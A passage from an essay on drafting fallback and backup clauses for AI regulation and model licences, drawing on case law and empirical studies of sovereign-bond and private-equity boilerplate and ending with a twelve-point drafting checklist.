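If the substitute cost $4 million a year, the developer would expect to lose $1 million by suing. The warning sign is therefore a large difference in cost between complying with the main rule and complying with its substitute.

Justice Gorsuch described the opposite problem in the US Supreme Court's *Barr v. American Assn. of Political Consultants, Inc*. The political consultants won their free speech argument but stayed bound by the ban, and Gorsuch asked why anyone would fight such a case "if the prize for winning is no relief at all". A substitute as burdensome as the original discourages weak lawsuits, but it also discourages challenges to rules that are unlawful.

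Dorf's distinction between substitutive and coercive fallbacks suggests that a legislature should use only a fallback it would be willing to enact for its own sake, even if nobody had challenged the main rule. A duty to show test records to the state passes that test, but a ban on selling any model until the developer drops its lawsuit does not.

### Clauses that age unused

People rarely check a clause that has never applied. The best evidence comes from government bonds. These have long contained a *pari passu* clause, which promises that the bonds rank equally with the government's other debts. In 2000 a Belgian court read such a clause to mean that Peru could not pay some creditors without also paying a creditor that had rejected its debt restructuring.

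Lawyers who disagreed with that reading could have clarified the clause in new bonds. In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott studied what these lawyers did. More than 90% of the later contracts left the clause unclarified, with no attempt to fix it. According to a review in Jotwell, most of the practitioners could not explain coherently and consistently what the clause was for.

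Correction was also slow after a bigger shock, when New York courts began applying a similar reading against Argentina in 2011. Choi et al. (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, found that meaningful revisions began to appear only in late 2014. In the meantime, governments and other borrowers issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected clause.

Gulati and Scott blame the delay on large law firms' need to handle many deals quickly. *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (2014) disputes their account of both the causes and the cure. The delay is better established than its cause.

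Some markets correct their contracts sooner. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Revising Boilerplate in Private Equity and Public Company Contracts* (2019) describes a sample of more than 600 contracts from 2005 to 2019 that all used a clause protecting a company's owners from its liabilities. Courts had limited the clause to contract claims. Few public company bonds changed it, but more than half of the private equity contracts did from 2012 onwards. Nearly every contract from the five leading private equity law firms changed it. Even these changes came late, since some of the court rulings dated from the 1990s.

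At industry meetings in 2012, senior lawyers had urged their colleagues to revise the clause, and the researchers suspect that agreeing on a standard revision was the deciding factor. In *Contract Hazards*, Choi, Gulati and Scott (2025) reach a similar conclusion from interviews with more than 200 market experts. Bonds and large loans are harder to fix because investors want standard contracts they can resell quickly. Merger agreements have no resale market, so lawyers can find and fix problems in them more easily.

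These studies cover standard terms in general, not fallback clauses specifically. An unused fallback, such as the bank polls in old LIBOR contracts, probably gets even less attention. A public AI model licence that thousands of developers copy probably resembles the bonds, while a negotiated compute agreement probably resembles the merger contracts.

An ageing clause often names a body, test or law that no longer exists. Terms that do not fit the deal are another warning sign. *Contractual Landmines* found provisions in government bonds that drafters had carelessly copied from corporate transactions. A model licence that refers to "the Borrower" probably contains text copied from a loan agreement in the same way.

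### Too many layers

Each fallback makes a text longer and adds assumptions to test. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, and eight have 256. Each fallback also leaves fewer cases for the next one to cover. In the licence example, a third legal basis with an independent 20% chance of holding would raise the total chance from 58% to 66.4%, but might double the length of the clause.

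Experts can misread a complicated clause. Choi and Gulati (2024), in *Consequential Damages Clauses*, describe showing law students a contract clause that the two professors thought was gibberish. Glenn West, a lawyer who specialises in mergers, later showed that the clause was horribly written but mostly worked. A court might have enforced it, but an engineer or a small company trying to comply would have had little chance of understanding it.

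Some layers may not be worth their length. Hoffman and Swedloff (2025) found that insurers doubt whether arbitration clauses and liability waivers materially change the risks they insure. This is the insurers' opinion rather than a measurement of losses, but they lose money if they misjudge such risks. A company could check whether another limit on liability is useful by asking its insurer whether the premium would change.

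The simplest test is to give the draft and one row of the table to two people who would have to comply, and ask each what they would do the next morning. If their answers differ, the drafter should simplify the text before adding to it.

### When to use a plain rule and amend it later

A plain rule is better than a layered one if the people who can amend it are few, willing to act, and able to fix a gap before it causes serious harm. Two companies that negotiate regularly, as Microsoft and OpenAI did over artificial general intelligence, may not need a clause for every possible event. A company can also amend its own safety framework quickly, although it may use that freedom to weaken a safeguard.

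A plain rule is also better when nobody can describe a sensible substitute yet. A detailed fallback for a liability system that no legislature has designed is mostly guesswork, and the parties may later have to negotiate their way out of it.

Layers are more useful where amendment is slow or impossible. A developer cannot change the licence on copies of a model that people already have, and amending a treaty may require every government's consent. Litigation over a statute can last for years, as it did with California's Design Code. Layers are also worth the trouble if a short gap in the rules could cause permanent harm, for example by letting someone release dangerous weights.

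Parties who choose a plain rule can still include a short holding term:

> *Holding term.* If a court order or a change in the law prevents a party from performing a term, both parties must keep following the rest of this agreement for 90 days while they negotiate a replacement. A party need not pay for anything it does not receive. If they do not agree within that time, either may end the agreement on 30 days' notice.

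This gives them time without requiring them to predict the ruling. It is unsuitable if one side would benefit from letting the negotiations fail.

### A checklist for the final draft

1. List the legal assumptions, and rewrite any term that a neutral definition can free from them.
2. Write out the combinations of rulings on the assumptions that remain.
3. For each combination, write down the surviving duties, who enforces them, and the dates on which they start and stop.
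4. Repeat the test for people whom a ruling or contract would treat differently, such as customers and strangers.
5. Estimate each fallback's chance of working on the assumption that the main rule has already failed.
6. Name the person or body that declares each trigger, and set a date or event that activates the fallback if they do nothing.
7. State what applies to conduct before a ruling, during an appeal and after a reversal.
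8. Compare the cost of complying with the main rule and with its substitute.
9. Check that penalties, definitions and cross-references still work in every combination.
10. Delete any layer that does not improve the result in at least one plausible combination.
11. Ask someone who must comply to explain what they would do after a particular ruling.
12. Name the person who will review the text, set a review date, and repeat the test after any ruling on a listed assumption.
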